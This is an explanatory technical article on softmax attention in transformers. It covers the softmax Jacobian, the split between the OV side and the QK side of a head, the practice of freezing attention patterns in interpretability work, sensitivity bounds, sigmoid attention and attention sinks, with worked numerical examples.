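# Softmax attention patterns and the practice of holding them fixed to make transformers linear

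## Attention heads, scores and softmax weights

A transformer is the type of neural network used in today's large language models. It takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces, at each position, a probability for every token that could come next. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between positions. For each token, a head computes raw scores for that token and the earlier ones, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head's output is a sum in which each of those tokens counts in proportion to its weight.

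Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithms inside trained networks, often record a head's softmax weights from one run of the model and then treat them as constants. The rest of the head is linear, so they can split it into parts and study each one separately. This analysis leaves out how the head computes its weights.

Jurafsky and Martin (2025) motivate attention in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". Replacing "tired" with "wide" makes "it" refer to the road instead of the chicken. A single fixed vector for "it" cannot capture that difference, so the model has to use information from other words. In their illustration, the attention weights for "it" are high on both "chicken" and "road", which makes sense because the text up to "it" leaves both readings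 open.

### The residual stream

The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. Each position then has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The term comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a 2021 Anthropic paper by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, whose vocabulary later surveys and textbooks adopted. The paper describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own.

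Two kinds of layer add to the stream. Attention layers contain several heads that run in parallel. MLP (feedforward) layers apply the same small network to each position separately, so they cannot move information between tokens. After the last layer, a matrix turns the final vector into logits, one unnormalized number per token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Since every component only adds to the stream, each logit is a sum of contributions from each head, each MLP layer and the original embedding. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives this sum in full, and much of the work on locating behavior inside models starts from it.

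Formulas for attention usually leave out normalization. Before each layer, modern models normalize the residual stream vector, typically by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The division is not linear, because the standard deviation depends on the vector. Ferrando and colleagues point out that it becomes linear if the analyst treats the standard deviation as a constant, much as researchers do with attention weights.

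### One head, step by step

Write $x_j$ for the residual stream vector at position $j$. A head has three learned matrices that it applies to these vectors, giving a query, a key and a value for each position:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j .$$

The query belongs to the position that receives information (the destination), while keys and values belong to the positions that information may come from (the sources). To compare destination $i$ with source $j$, the head takes the dot product of query and key and divides it by the square root of their length $d_k$. The result is the attention score:

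$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} .$$

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced both the transformer and the division of scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$. If the components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. The paper's heads had $d_k = 64$, so an unscaled score would typically be about 8 away from zero, and a gap of 8 between two scores makes one weight roughly 3,000 times the other. Vaswani et al. suspected that scores this large would push the softmax into regions where the gradients needed for training are extremely small. Dividing by 8 brings a score's typical size back to 1.

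A model that predicts the next token must not have access to later tokens, so the head then applies a causal mask, which replaces the score of every source after the destination with minus infinity. The softmax turns the row of scores for destination $i$ into attention weights $a_{ij}$. Masked sources get a weight of exactly zero, which no finite score could produce.

Finally the head adds up the values in proportion to their weights and multiplies the sum by an output matrix $W_O$, which brings it back to the size of the residual stream. All of this fits in one line:

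$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

The original transformer had eight heads per layer and a residual stream of 512 numbers. Vaswani and colleagues described the layer as concatenating the eight heads' results and multiplying them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that the output is identical if this matrix is split into eight blocks, each head's result is multiplied by its own block, and the eight products are added. Researchers can therefore study each head separately.

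In the last formula, the weights $a_{ij}$ together form the head's attention pattern. They determine how much each source counts, and they depend on the queries and keys, which make up the QK side of the head. The matrix product $W_O W_V$, the OV side, determines what a source contributes at a given weight. The two sides share no parameters, and each is fairly simple on its own. A score is linear in the destination's vector and linear in the source's vector, and the OV side is a single fixed matrix.

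Some heads in the one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied illustrate the separate roles of the QK and OV circuits. The tokenizer usually attached the preceding space to a word, so " Ralph" with a space was one token, while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph split into "R" and "alph". These heads partly specialized in completing such split words. The QK circuit gave a high score to attention from "R" to an earlier " Ralph", and the OV circuit turned whatever weight " Ralph" received into a higher logit for "alph".

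The separation also causes prediction errors, which is decent evidence that it is more than a convenient notation. Suppose a head gives weight to an earlier "keep" from both "in" and "at", and helps predict "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The OV side's output does not depend on which of the two words the weight came from, so the head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues report frequently finding such errors.

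### The softmax and its two basic properties

For scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ the softmax assigns the weights

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + \dots + e^{s_n}} .$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to 1. Because the denominator contains every score, the weight on one token depends on the destination and all the available source tokens, as Elhage and colleagues note in a footnote to their account of the QK side.

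For example, suppose one destination token has three sources, with scores 2, 1 and 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, each value is a single number (1, 0 and −1) and the example omits the output matrix.

| Source token | Score | Exponential | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 1 | 0.665 |
| Second | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0.090 | −1 | −0.090 |
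| Sum | | 11.107 | 1 | | 0.575 |

The head's output is about 0.575. The second token takes almost a quarter of the weight but adds nothing to the output, since its value is zero. It still affects the result because it leaves less weight for the other two tokens.

Adding the same constant $c$ to all three scores leaves the weights unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential and their sum in the denominator by $e^c$, which cancels. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 therefore give exactly the weights in the table. The weight for a score depends on how far it is from the other scores. A score of 2 gets about two thirds of the weight when the other scores are 1 and 0, but one third when they are both 2.

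Some models add a fixed bias vector to every key. For a given query, that vector adds the same amount to every score, so the scores may look very different but the softmax weights don't change. More generally, any part of a score that depends only on the destination has no effect on the weights. Elhage and colleagues remark that the entries on the QK side are not comparable between different queries and that they know of no clearly right way to normalize them. This is probably at least partly because adding a constant to all of a query's scores leaves its weights unchanged.

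The second property concerns pairs of tokens. Two weights for the same query share a denominator, so it disappears when one divides them:

$$\frac{a_i}{a_j} = e^{\,s_i - s_j} .$$

In the example, the first score exceeds the second by 1 and the third by 2, so the first weight is $e \approx 2.718$ times the second and $e^2 \approx 7.389$ times the third. Adding a hundred more tokens to the sequence, whatever their scores, would make all three weights smaller but leave these ratios unchanged.

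Taking logarithms gives $s_i - s_j = \log(a_i/a_j)$, so the weights determine every difference between scores. Two sets of scores therefore produce the same weights only if they differ by a constant. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) states both this result and the log-ratio formula. A researcher can recover the scores from recorded attention weights up to an additive constant, but cannot tell from the weights alone where the scores came from or what they would have been on a different input.

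Multiplying the scores, unlike shifting them, changes the weights. Doubling the scores in the example to 4, 2 and 0 gives weights of about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The order stays the same, but the pattern becomes more concentrated.

### Entropy as a measure of spread

To compare how concentrated two patterns are, researchers use entropy:

$$H = -\sum_j a_j \log a_j ,$$

where a weight of zero contributes nothing. Entropy is zero when a single token has all the weight. It reaches its maximum, $\log n$, when $n$ tokens have equal weights. With natural logarithms the example has an entropy of about 0.83, against a maximum of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, and the version with doubled scores comes out at about 0.44. The exponential of the entropy is often easier to read, since it works as an effective number of tokens: about 2.3 for the original weights and 1.55 after the doubling.

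A head is near-one-hot on a given input when its entropy is close to zero, and diffuse when it spreads its weight over many tokens. The same head can be near-one-hot on one sentence and diffuse on the next. Entropy doesn't depend on which tokens receive the weight or what values they hold. In the example, swapping the first and third weights would leave the entropy at 0.83 but change the output from 0.575 to −0.575.

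### Patching, ablation and gradients

Activation patching is one of three basic ways to measure how much part of a model matters to its output. Researchers replace an internal activation with the value it takes on another input, let the model finish its computation, and measure how the output changes. This usually takes three runs, one on each input and a third with the replacement in place. Ferrando and colleagues give an example in which patching a single MLP output flips a model's prediction from "Italy" to "France".

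Ablation replaces an activation with an uninformative value, commonly zero or the component's average over many inputs. Zeros are riskier because they may put the model in a state unlike any that ordinary text produces.

A gradient is the list of derivatives of an output with respect to many internal quantities. Each derivative is the rate at which the output responds to a very small change in one of them. A single backward pass through the network computes all of these derivatives without replacing any of the quantities, whereas patching needs a new run for every component. This makes gradients attractive for large models, provided that the response to a small change is a fair guide to the response to a large one.

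On the values in the running example, all three agree. The derivative of the output with respect to the first value is 0.665, which is just the first weight. Patching that value from 1 to 3 should then raise the output by twice 0.665, from 0.575 to about 1.906, and it does exactly that. Ablating the value to zero lowers the output by 0.665, to −0.090, again as the derivative predicts. With the weights constant the output is

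$$0.665\,v_1 + 0.245\,v_2 + 0.090\,v_3 ,$$

and for a linear function like this one, the effect of a large change is a scaled-up version of the effect of a small one.

The agreement depends on changing the values without changing the scores. In a real head, the residual stream vector at a source position feeds both the key and the value there, so patching that vector generally changes the score too, and through the shared denominator, the weights on all the other tokens. An analysis with constant weights includes the patch's effect through the values but omits its effect through the scores. The value of the practice depends on what researchers gain from the resulting linear function and how much of the model's behavior it leaves out.

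## How changing one attention score changes every weight

How much an analysis with constant weights leaves out depends on how strongly the weights respond to the scores. As before, $s_j$ and $a_j$ are the score and weight of source $j$ for a single destination token. The weighted average of the values, before the head applies its output matrix, is $o = \sum_j a_j v_j$.

### The softmax Jacobian

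The logarithm of a weight is a difference of two terms:

$$\log a_i = s_i - \log \sum_k e^{s_k} .$$

A small increase in $s_j$ raises the second term at the rate $e^{s_j} / \sum_k e^{s_k}$, which is just $a_j$. It raises the first term only if $i$ and $j$ are the same token. Writing $1[i=j]$ for a number that equals 1 when the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise, the derivative of $\log a_i$ is $1[i=j] - a_j$. Multiplying by $a_i$ gives the derivative of the weight itself:

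$$\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial s_j} = a_i\,\big(1[i=j] - a_j\big) .$$

The matrix of these derivatives is the Jacobian of the softmax. As a token's score increases, its weight $a_j$ rises at the rate $a_j(1-a_j)$, which peaks at 1/4 when the weight is 1/2. Every other weight $a_i$ falls at the rate $a_i a_j$, in proportion to its size, so the ratios between the other weights stay the same.

For the running example, with scores 2, 1 and 0, the Jacobian is:

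| | First score | Second score | Third score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weight | 0.223 | −0.163 | −0.060 |
| Second weight | −0.163 | 0.185 | −0.022 |
| Third weight | −0.060 | −0.022 | 0.082 |

Raising the second score by 0.1 adds about 0.018 to the second weight. The first token's weight falls by about 0.016 and the third's by about 0.002, in proportion to their original weights.

Each column of the Jacobian sums to zero because the weights must still add up to 1 after the change. The matrix is symmetric, so each row sums to zero too. A row sum is the effect on one weight of raising all the scores equally, so a zero row sum is the derivative form of the rule that adding a constant to every score leaves the weights unchanged. The null space of the Jacobian contains only these uniform shifts, because the softmax gives every unmasked token a positive weight, so any other small change to the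 scores changes the weights.

The Jacobian is also a covariance matrix. If we draw one source token at random, using the attention weights as probabilities, we can record the draw as a list with a 1 for the chosen token and 0 for the rest. The expected value of this list is the list of weights. Two different entries of the list can never both be 1, so their covariance is $0 - a_i a_j$, which is the Jacobian's off-diagonal entry. The variance of a single entry is $a_i - a_i^2$, which is the diagonal entry.

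It follows that if each token has a number attached to it and the scores change slightly, the attention-weighted average of those numbers changes by their covariance with the score changes, computed under the same weights. If the numbers are the score changes themselves, this covariance is a variance, which cannot be negative, so on balance weight moves toward the tokens whose scores rose.

### From the weights to the output

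The effect of one score on the output is the sum of its effects on all the weights, each multiplied by the corresponding value:

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial s_j} = \sum_i a_i\big(1[i=j]-a_j\big)\,v_i = a_j v_j - a_j \sum_i a_i v_i = a_j\,(v_j - o) .$$

Attending more to a token therefore changes the output only if the token's value differs from the current average. If all the values were the same, no change to the scores could affect the output. In the running example, the derivatives of the output with respect to the three scores are 0.283, −0.141 and −0.142. Raising the score of the second token, whose value is zero, lowers the output almost as fast as raising the score of the third, whose value is −1. The second token's value is closer to the average, but its much larger weight makes up for this.

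The average $o$ includes token $j$ itself. Let $r$ be the average value of the other tokens, with their weights rescaled to add up to 1. Then $v_j - o = (1-a_j)(v_j - r)$, so the derivative is $a_j(1-a_j)(v_j - r)$. It is small when token $j$ has almost none of the weight or almost all of it, even if $v_j$ is far from $r$.

The same expression recurs in work on training. *SUS backprop*, a 2025 paper on cheaper training with long inputs, needs the effect of a token's key on the output. *SUS backprop* (2025) gives it as $a_j(v_j - o)$ times the query, because the query determines how much a change in the key moves the score. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, carry the derivative through to the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Let $u$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $o$, and let $b_j = u \cdot v_j$, which measures how much more weight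 on token $j$ would increase the loss. They find

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = a_j\Big(b_j - \sum_k a_k b_k\Big) .$$

Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the scores of tokens whose values reduce the loss more than the current average does, and lowers the others. The gradient for a value is the sum, over destinations, of each destination's $u$ times the weight it gives to the token. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the two gradients reinforce each other, because a destination gives more weight to a helpful value, and the extra weight makes that destination's errors affect the value more. They derive this for a single head and test it on small synthetic tasks, so their work is stronger evidence for the algebra than for how large models train.

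### The OV-side and QK-side terms

In a real head, changing a residual stream vector changes values and scores together. For small changes the effects add:

$$do = \underbrace{\sum_j a_j\, dv_j}_{\text{OV-side term}} + \underbrace{\sum_j a_j (v_j - o)\, ds_j}_{\text{QK-side term}} .$$

The OV-side term is the effect of changing the content that attention moves while keeping the attention weights at their current values. The QK-side term is the effect of changing the weights. Freezing the attention pattern keeps the first term in full and sets the second to zero.

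*Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention* (2026), which studies attention over time steps, makes the same split under the names "value path" and "weight path", then divides the weight path into a part through the query and a part through the keys. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, likewise write the derivative of a whole attention layer as one value term and two score terms. A change at a source token alters its key and so affects only that token's score, while a change at the destination alters the query and can change every score in the row.

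Suppose, for example, that a patch to the first source raises its value from 1 to 1.1 and its score from 2 to 2.1. The OV-side term is $0.665 \times 0.1$, or about 0.067, and the QK-side term is $0.283 \times 0.1$, or about 0.028. Together they predict a rise of 0.095, and recomputing the softmax gives 0.096. A frozen pattern would capture only the 0.067, about 69% of the true effect.

The remaining discrepancy of about 0.002 comes from two places. The weights do not respond to the score in a perfectly straight line, and the new value arrives with a new weight, so the two changes multiply. For changes of any size the exact identity is

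$$\Delta o = \sum_j a_j\,\Delta v_j + \sum_j \Delta a_j\, v_j + \sum_j \Delta a_j\,\Delta v_j ,$$

and a large patch can make the last sum substantial. It has no natural home on either side of the head, since it vanishes if either the values or the weights stay as they were.

### The exact effect of moving one score

The softmax is simple enough that there is no need to approximate when a single score moves. Raising $s_j$ by $D$ multiplies one exponential by $e^D$ and leaves the rest alone. The odds of the token, meaning its weight divided by the combined weight of all the others, therefore grow by exactly that factor:

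$$\frac{a_j'}{1-a_j'} = e^{D}\,\frac{a_j}{1-a_j} .$$

The other weights shrink in proportion, each by the factor $(1-a_j')/(1-a_j)$. Their average value $r$ does not change, so the new output is

$$o' = o + (a_j' - a_j)(v_j - r) .$$

As the score increases from minus infinity to plus infinity, the output moves along a straight line from $r$ to $v_j$, but its position on that line is a nonlinear function of the score.

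In the running example, raising the third score from 0 to 2 multiplies the third token's odds by $e^2$, from $0.090/0.910$, or about 0.099, to about 0.731, which corresponds to a weight of 0.422. The first and second weights are both multiplied by 0.635, falling from 0.665 to 0.422 and from 0.245 to 0.155. The first and third tokens now have equal weights and opposite values, so the output falls from 0.575 to 0.

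The derivative for the third score was −0.142, so a first-order estimate for raising the score by 2 is a fall of 0.284, about half the true fall. The estimate is too small because the slope steepens as the third token gains weight, reaching −0.422 by the end. Lowering the score from 0 to −2 raises the output by 0.133, but the same derivative predicts a rise of 0.284. A rise that large is impossible, because removing the third token completely would raise the output by only 0.156. Gradient estimates can be much less accurate when attention is saturated.

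When several scores change at once, each weight gains a factor $e^{\Delta s_i}$ and the head divides by the new total:

$$a_i' = \frac{a_i\, e^{\Delta s_i}}{\sum_k a_k\, e^{\Delta s_k}} .$$

A token can lose weight even when its score rises, if the scores of competing tokens rise more. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) account for this in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* when tracing why a head attends where it does. They count an earlier component as important for an attention weight if it raises the token's score relative to the competing tokens, and they evaluate the whole row of weights whenever they remove a component's contribution.

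### Bounds on sensitivity

A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio between the change in its output and the change in its input, over all possible pairs of inputs. If the constant is finite, a small change to any input can have only a limited effect on the output. Nair (2025) proved in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that the softmax's constant is exactly 1/2. Many earlier papers had assumed 1, and one had reported 1/4.

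If the size of a change is measured by the sum of its absolute entries, the Lipschitz constant is the largest sum of absolute values in any column of the Jacobian. Column $j$ has $a_j(1-a_j)$ on the diagonal, and the absolute values of its other entries add up to the same amount, for a total of $2a_j(1-a_j)$. This total is largest when $a_j = 1/2$, where it equals 1/2. Because the Jacobian is symmetric, the same bound holds when the size of a change is its largest absolute entry. A standard inequality between matrix norms extends the bound to the measures in between, including Euclidean length.

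Nair also perturbed attention scores that GPT-2 and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model produced on text from two benchmarks. On one benchmark, the largest ratios were 0.4999 and 0.4995, so real heads come very close to the theoretical limit on some inputs. These are maxima over many score vectors and don't describe a typical head. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) shows that the Jacobian at a particular pattern stretches Euclidean length by at most a factor of $p(1-p+q)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the two largest weights. In the running example, this bound is 0.385 and the true maximum is 0.371. The bound is small when the pattern is nearly one-hot or spread evenly over many tokens.

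Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard dot-product attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant, even though softmax is bounded. A 2026 review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, still gives this as the state of knowledge and adds that attention has finite local constants, which apply in a neighborhood of a given input.

Their proof uses an input vector of zero, and a one-dimensional version is easy to check. Three tokens have inputs 0, $M$ and $-M$, each score is the product of the destination's input and the source's input, and each value equals its input. The first token is the destination, and there is no causal mask. Its scores are all zero, so it attends equally to all three tokens and its output is their mean, 0. When the destination's input changes slightly, the OV-side term changes the output at a rate of 1/3,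 the weight the token gives itself. The QK-side term adds $\tfrac{1}{3}(M \cdot M) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-M)(-M) = 2M^2/3$, which is the variance of the inputs under the attention weights. The total rate grows without limit as $M$ increases, from about 67 at $M = 10$ to about 6,667 at $M = 100$.

The two results differ because the bound of 1/2 covers only the softmax, the middle step of the calculation, where it limits how much the weights change when the scores change. Before the softmax, a small change in one vector is multiplied by the size of the other vector in the dot product. After the softmax, the head multiplies the changes in the weights by the values. Both factors grow with the inputs, so the bound on the softmax does not by itself limit how much the head's output changes.

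Yudin and colleagues make this visible in a bound for a whole head, before the output matrix. Let $P$ be the attention pattern as a matrix, $X$ the matrix of input vectors, $A$ the matrix that turns pairs of inputs into scores, and $J_i$ the softmax Jacobian for destination $i$. With $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ for the most that a matrix can stretch a vector, the local Lipschitz constant is at most

$$\lVert W_V\rVert \Big( \lVert P\rVert + 2\,\lVert X\rVert^2\,\lVert A\rVert\,\max_i \lVert J_i\rVert \Big) .$$

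The first part in the brackets corresponds to the OV-side term and depends on the inputs only through the pattern. The second corresponds to the QK-side term and grows with the square of the input vectors' size. If two inputs produced the same pattern but one had vectors ten times as large, its second part would be a hundred times as large.

In a transformer, however, normalization layers keep the vectors that enter attention within a fixed range, which depends on the model's parameters. Castin and colleagues show that when the vectors are bounded in this way, the Lipschitz constant is finite and grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. This holds with or without a causal mask. They also prove that the worst case does grow at this rate, as long as sequences are not astronomically long.

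The researchers also measured local constants on ordinary text, using two older language models, BERT and GPT-2, and passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a news dataset. In BERT and in a randomly initialized GPT-2, the constant grew roughly like $n^{1/4}$, where $n$ is the passage length. At that rate, making a passage 16 times as long would about double the sensitivity, compared with quadrupling it on inputs that the researchers constructed to be difficult. In the trained GPT-2, however, the constant could grow faster than $\sqrt{n}$, apparently because longer passages came with larger vectors after normalization.

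The QK-side term can be small even when the input range is large. Castin and colleagues found that scaling up almost any fixed set of input vectors eventually puts nearly all of each destination's weight on one token. The softmax Jacobian then shrinks exponentially, faster than the squared input size grows, so only the OV-side term remains. The zero input in Kim and colleagues' proof is an exception because its scores stay tied at every scale. Castin and colleagues consider the limit an oversimplified model, since real attention patterns usually have more than one sizable weight per row.

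### Sigmoid attention

The coupling between tokens comes from the shared denominator, and some models do without it. In sigmoid attention, each weight is a function of its own score alone:

$$w_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_j + b)}} ,$$

where $b$ is a constant. The derivative of $w_j$ with respect to its own score is $w_j(1-w_j)$, and its derivatives with respect to all other scores are zero. Raising a score therefore changes the output at the rate $w_j(1-w_j)\,v_j$. The token's value appears here by itself, where the softmax has its difference from the average.

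Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024), in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, recommend setting $b = -\log n$, which stops the total weight from growing with the length of the text. With this choice, the running example has weights of 0.711, 0.475 and 0.25 and an output of 0.461. The weights add to 1.437, and adding a constant to all three scores would change them. Raising the third score to 2 lifts the third weight to 0.711 and leaves the first two unchanged. Raising the second score has no effect on the output because the second value is zero.

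In such a model, a patch that changes a token's key also changes that token's weight, and freezing the pattern would still leave out that change. But the change would be limited to that token's weight, which makes it easier to track than a redistribution over the whole row.

Ramapuram and colleagues derive a sensitivity bound for sigmoid attention that grows with the average squared size of the inputs, and compare it with a worst case for softmax attention that grows exponentially. This comparison overstates the practical difference. The exponential case comes from Castin and colleagues, who note that it requires far longer sequences than any real text, and Ramapuram and colleagues acknowledge that their own bound does not describe the average case. Their measurements are more informative, and show that sigmoid attention with the recommended $b$ had smaller Jacobian norms than softmax attention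 at the sequence lengths they tested.

The coupling does not seem essential to good performance. In language models with 7 billion parameters, sigmoid attention averaged 59.6% on a set of English benchmarks, and softmax attention averaged 59.0%. Both models had an extra normalization layer after attention. In models with 1 billion parameters and sequences of 4,096 tokens, but without that layer, training with sigmoid attention was slightly unstable, and the average was 48.2%, compared with 49.2% for softmax.

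## What the softmax normalization computes

The sigmoid experiments show that a language model can do without a shared denominator, but a model that has one can use it. Dividing by the sum of the exponentials compares each score with all the others, so the result can carry information that no single score contains. This lets a head pick the best match among its sources, switch itself off, count tokens, and multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. The evidence for these uses is uneven. Trained language models routinely switch heads off, but most of the evidence on counting comes from networks whose weights researchers set by hand.

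### Selecting the best match

Suppose a head has to find the earlier token that best fits its query. With sigmoid attention, each weight depends only on its own score, so the head needs a threshold that separates good matches from poor ones on every input. Softmax removes this need because its weights depend only on the differences between scores. For example, scores of 6, 2 and 1 give the first token a weight of 0.976, and so do scores of 2, −2 and −3.

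The gap that a head needs depends on the number of competitors. If the best of $n$ tokens beats each of the others by $D$, its weight is

$$\frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-D}} .$$

If one token's score is 10 higher than every other token's, softmax gives it a weight of 0.957 among 1,000 tokens, but only 0.18 among 100,000. The lead must grow with the logarithm of the context length to keep the weight the same. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, cite a 2024 proof by Veličković and colleagues that attention over a whole context must eventually lose its sharpness as the context grows, because a finite set of tokens limits how far apart a trained model's scores can be.

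A frozen pattern shows which token had the highest score and, through the ratios between the weights, by how much. It does not update when another token's score becomes the highest. If a patch raises the second score in the example from 2 to 8, the recomputed weight on the second token is 0.88, but the frozen weight stays at 0.018 and the head still moves mostly the first token's value.

### Switching a head off

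A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so it cannot set them all to zero, even when no token is useful. It can still produce a small output by putting most of its weight on a token whose value is small. If this token has weight $a$ and a value of zero, the output is $(1-a)\,r$, where $r$ is the weighted average of the other tokens' values. When $a = 0.9$, the output is a tenth of $r$.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named such tokens "attention sinks" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted to run models on very long texts while storing the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. With the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 5,158 on a book of 65,000 tokens. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 lowered it to 5.40. The meaning of those four tokens hardly mattered, since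 replacing them with line breaks worked almost as well, at 5.60.

According to Xiao and colleagues, dropping the first tokens removes a large part of the softmax denominator. If a head puts 0.9 of its weight on a sink, removing the sink multiplies every other weight by ten, so a head that had written almost nothing to the residual stream now writes a large vector. Models differ in how much they depend on the first tokens. Falcon-7B's perplexity rose only from 12.12 to 17.90 without them.

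Sinks are very common. In GPT2-Medium, the first token receives 52% of all attention, according to *From Attention to Activation* (2024). A survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), lists reports of sinks in BERT, image models and models that combine text with other media. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) measured the share of heads whose average weight on the first token exceeds 0.3. On ordinary text, this share was 99% in LLaMA3-8B and 77% in GPT2-XL. On random sequences of tokens, it was still 91% in LLaMA3-8B.

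In LLaMA3-8B, the first token's residual stream vector is far larger than the others, but normalization and the head's matrices turn it into an unusually small key and value. The key still gets high scores because it points in nearly the same direction as most queries. In the small GPT-2 model, a fixed bias vector in the queries has a similar effect. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) reports that setting this bias to zero drastically reduces the sink. The bias affects the softmax because its dot product differs from one key to the next, whereas a bias on the keys would add the same amount to all of a query's scores and cancel.

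#### Evidence that the normalization causes sinks

Gu and colleagues also trained a series of small models, each with about 60 million parameters, changing one thing at a time. In the standard version, 18% of heads had a sink on the first token. When they gave every head an extra learned key whose value was fixed at zero, 73% of heads had a sink on that key and none had one on the first token, with practically the same prediction loss. When they gave the extra key a large fixed value instead, the sinks moved back to the first token. Heads apparently put surplus weight where it contributes little, and they use the first token when the architecture has no better place for it.

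Another of their comparisons isolates the effect of normalization. Models with sigmoid attention had sinks in only 0.4% of heads, but when the researchers divided the sigmoid weights by their sum, the share rose to 30%. At 1 billion parameters, the share was 45% with softmax and 2.5% with unnormalized sigmoid attention, which had a slightly higher loss (3.10 instead of 3.07).

Two papers from 2026 support this. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* proves that on a task with a trigger token, a softmax model can reach a low loss only if it has a strong sink at every position without the trigger. In the paper's experiments, a model with ReLU attention, which does not normalize, solved the same task with almost no weight on the first token. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* compares the 7-billion-parameter softmax and sigmoid models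 that Ramapuram and colleagues released and finds that the softmax model is more likely to form sinks.

#### What sinks are good for

Barbero and colleagues describe a first-layer head in Gemma 7B that works like an if-else statement. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it sharply. Otherwise, it attends to the beginning-of-text token. Of all the tokens, the beginning-of-text token has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe has the largest, so the head's output is large after an apostrophe and very small otherwise.

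They argue more broadly that deep models need many inactive heads. Attention averages vectors from different positions, and many layers of averaging can make the positions too similar to tell apart. Sinks slow this down. If this is right, models trained with longer contexts should have stronger sinks. They tested this by training models of about 120 million parameters on the same number of tokens but with different context lengths. Sinks were nearly absent at a context length of 128 and much more common at longer ones, although all the models reached similar losses.

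Larger models should also have stronger sinks. In Llama 3.1, the share of heads with an average weight above 0.8 on the first token was 46% at 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. But Gu and colleagues, who used a lower threshold, found a clear increase with size in only one of five model families, so the effect of size is less certain than that of context length.

Barbero and colleagues also changed a single word in Gemma's input, "greatest" to "best", and found that the change spread much further through the model when they removed the beginning marker. However, removing the marker may simply break the model, which weakens this evidence. In one of their own small models, which always had the marker in first position during training, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

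A frozen pattern correctly shows that a head is off on the recorded input, but not what would turn it on. If a researcher records the Gemma head on a text without an apostrophe and then patches in an apostrophe's vector at the previous position, the real head would switch on. With the frozen pattern, the apostrophe's large value gets the original token's tiny weight, so the patch appears to have almost no effect. Checking whether a head attends to a sink by default therefore helps researchers judge how far to trust its frozen pattern.

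### Other ways to switch a head off

Evan Miller proposed in 2023 to add 1 to the softmax denominator:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{1 + \sum_k e^{s_k}} .$$

Adding 1 to the softmax denominator is equivalent to adding a token whose key and value are both zero, as Xiao and colleagues point out. The weights on the real tokens can now add up to less than 1. In the running example, with scores 2, 1 and 0, they add up to 0.917, and the output falls from 0.575 to 0.528. Subtracting 3 from every score would leave an ordinary softmax unchanged, but with the added 1 it lowers the total weight to 0.356 and the output to 0.205.

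OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models replace the constant with a learned term $e^b$, where each head has its own $b$, as *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) explains. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that a learned term of this kind amounts to an ordinary softmax followed by a gate. With $Z$ for the sum of the exponentials over the real tokens and $\sigma$ for the sigmoid function,

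$$\frac{e^{s_j}}{e^b + Z} = \frac{e^{s_j}}{Z}\cdot\frac{Z}{e^b + Z} = a_j\,\sigma(\log Z - b) .$$

An ordinary softmax discards the overall level of the scores. With the extra term, that level determines how much the head writes, without changing the ratios between the tokens' weights.

So far, extra terms of this kind have not fully replaced the first-token sink. Xiao and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model with Miller's version, and it still needed several initial tokens in memory to reach its best perplexity. A model with a learned sink token at the start of every training text needed only that token. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) still finds first-token sinks in gpt-oss, and hypothesizes that the model relies on the first token because its learned term has no value vector and so cannot add a constant to the output.

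I think another difference, whether the score depends on the query, is at least as likely to matter. It does for a learned key or a learned sink token, but the terms in Miller's version and in gpt-oss have the same score for every query. Gu and colleagues' extra key also had no useful value vector, yet it absorbed the sinks completely.

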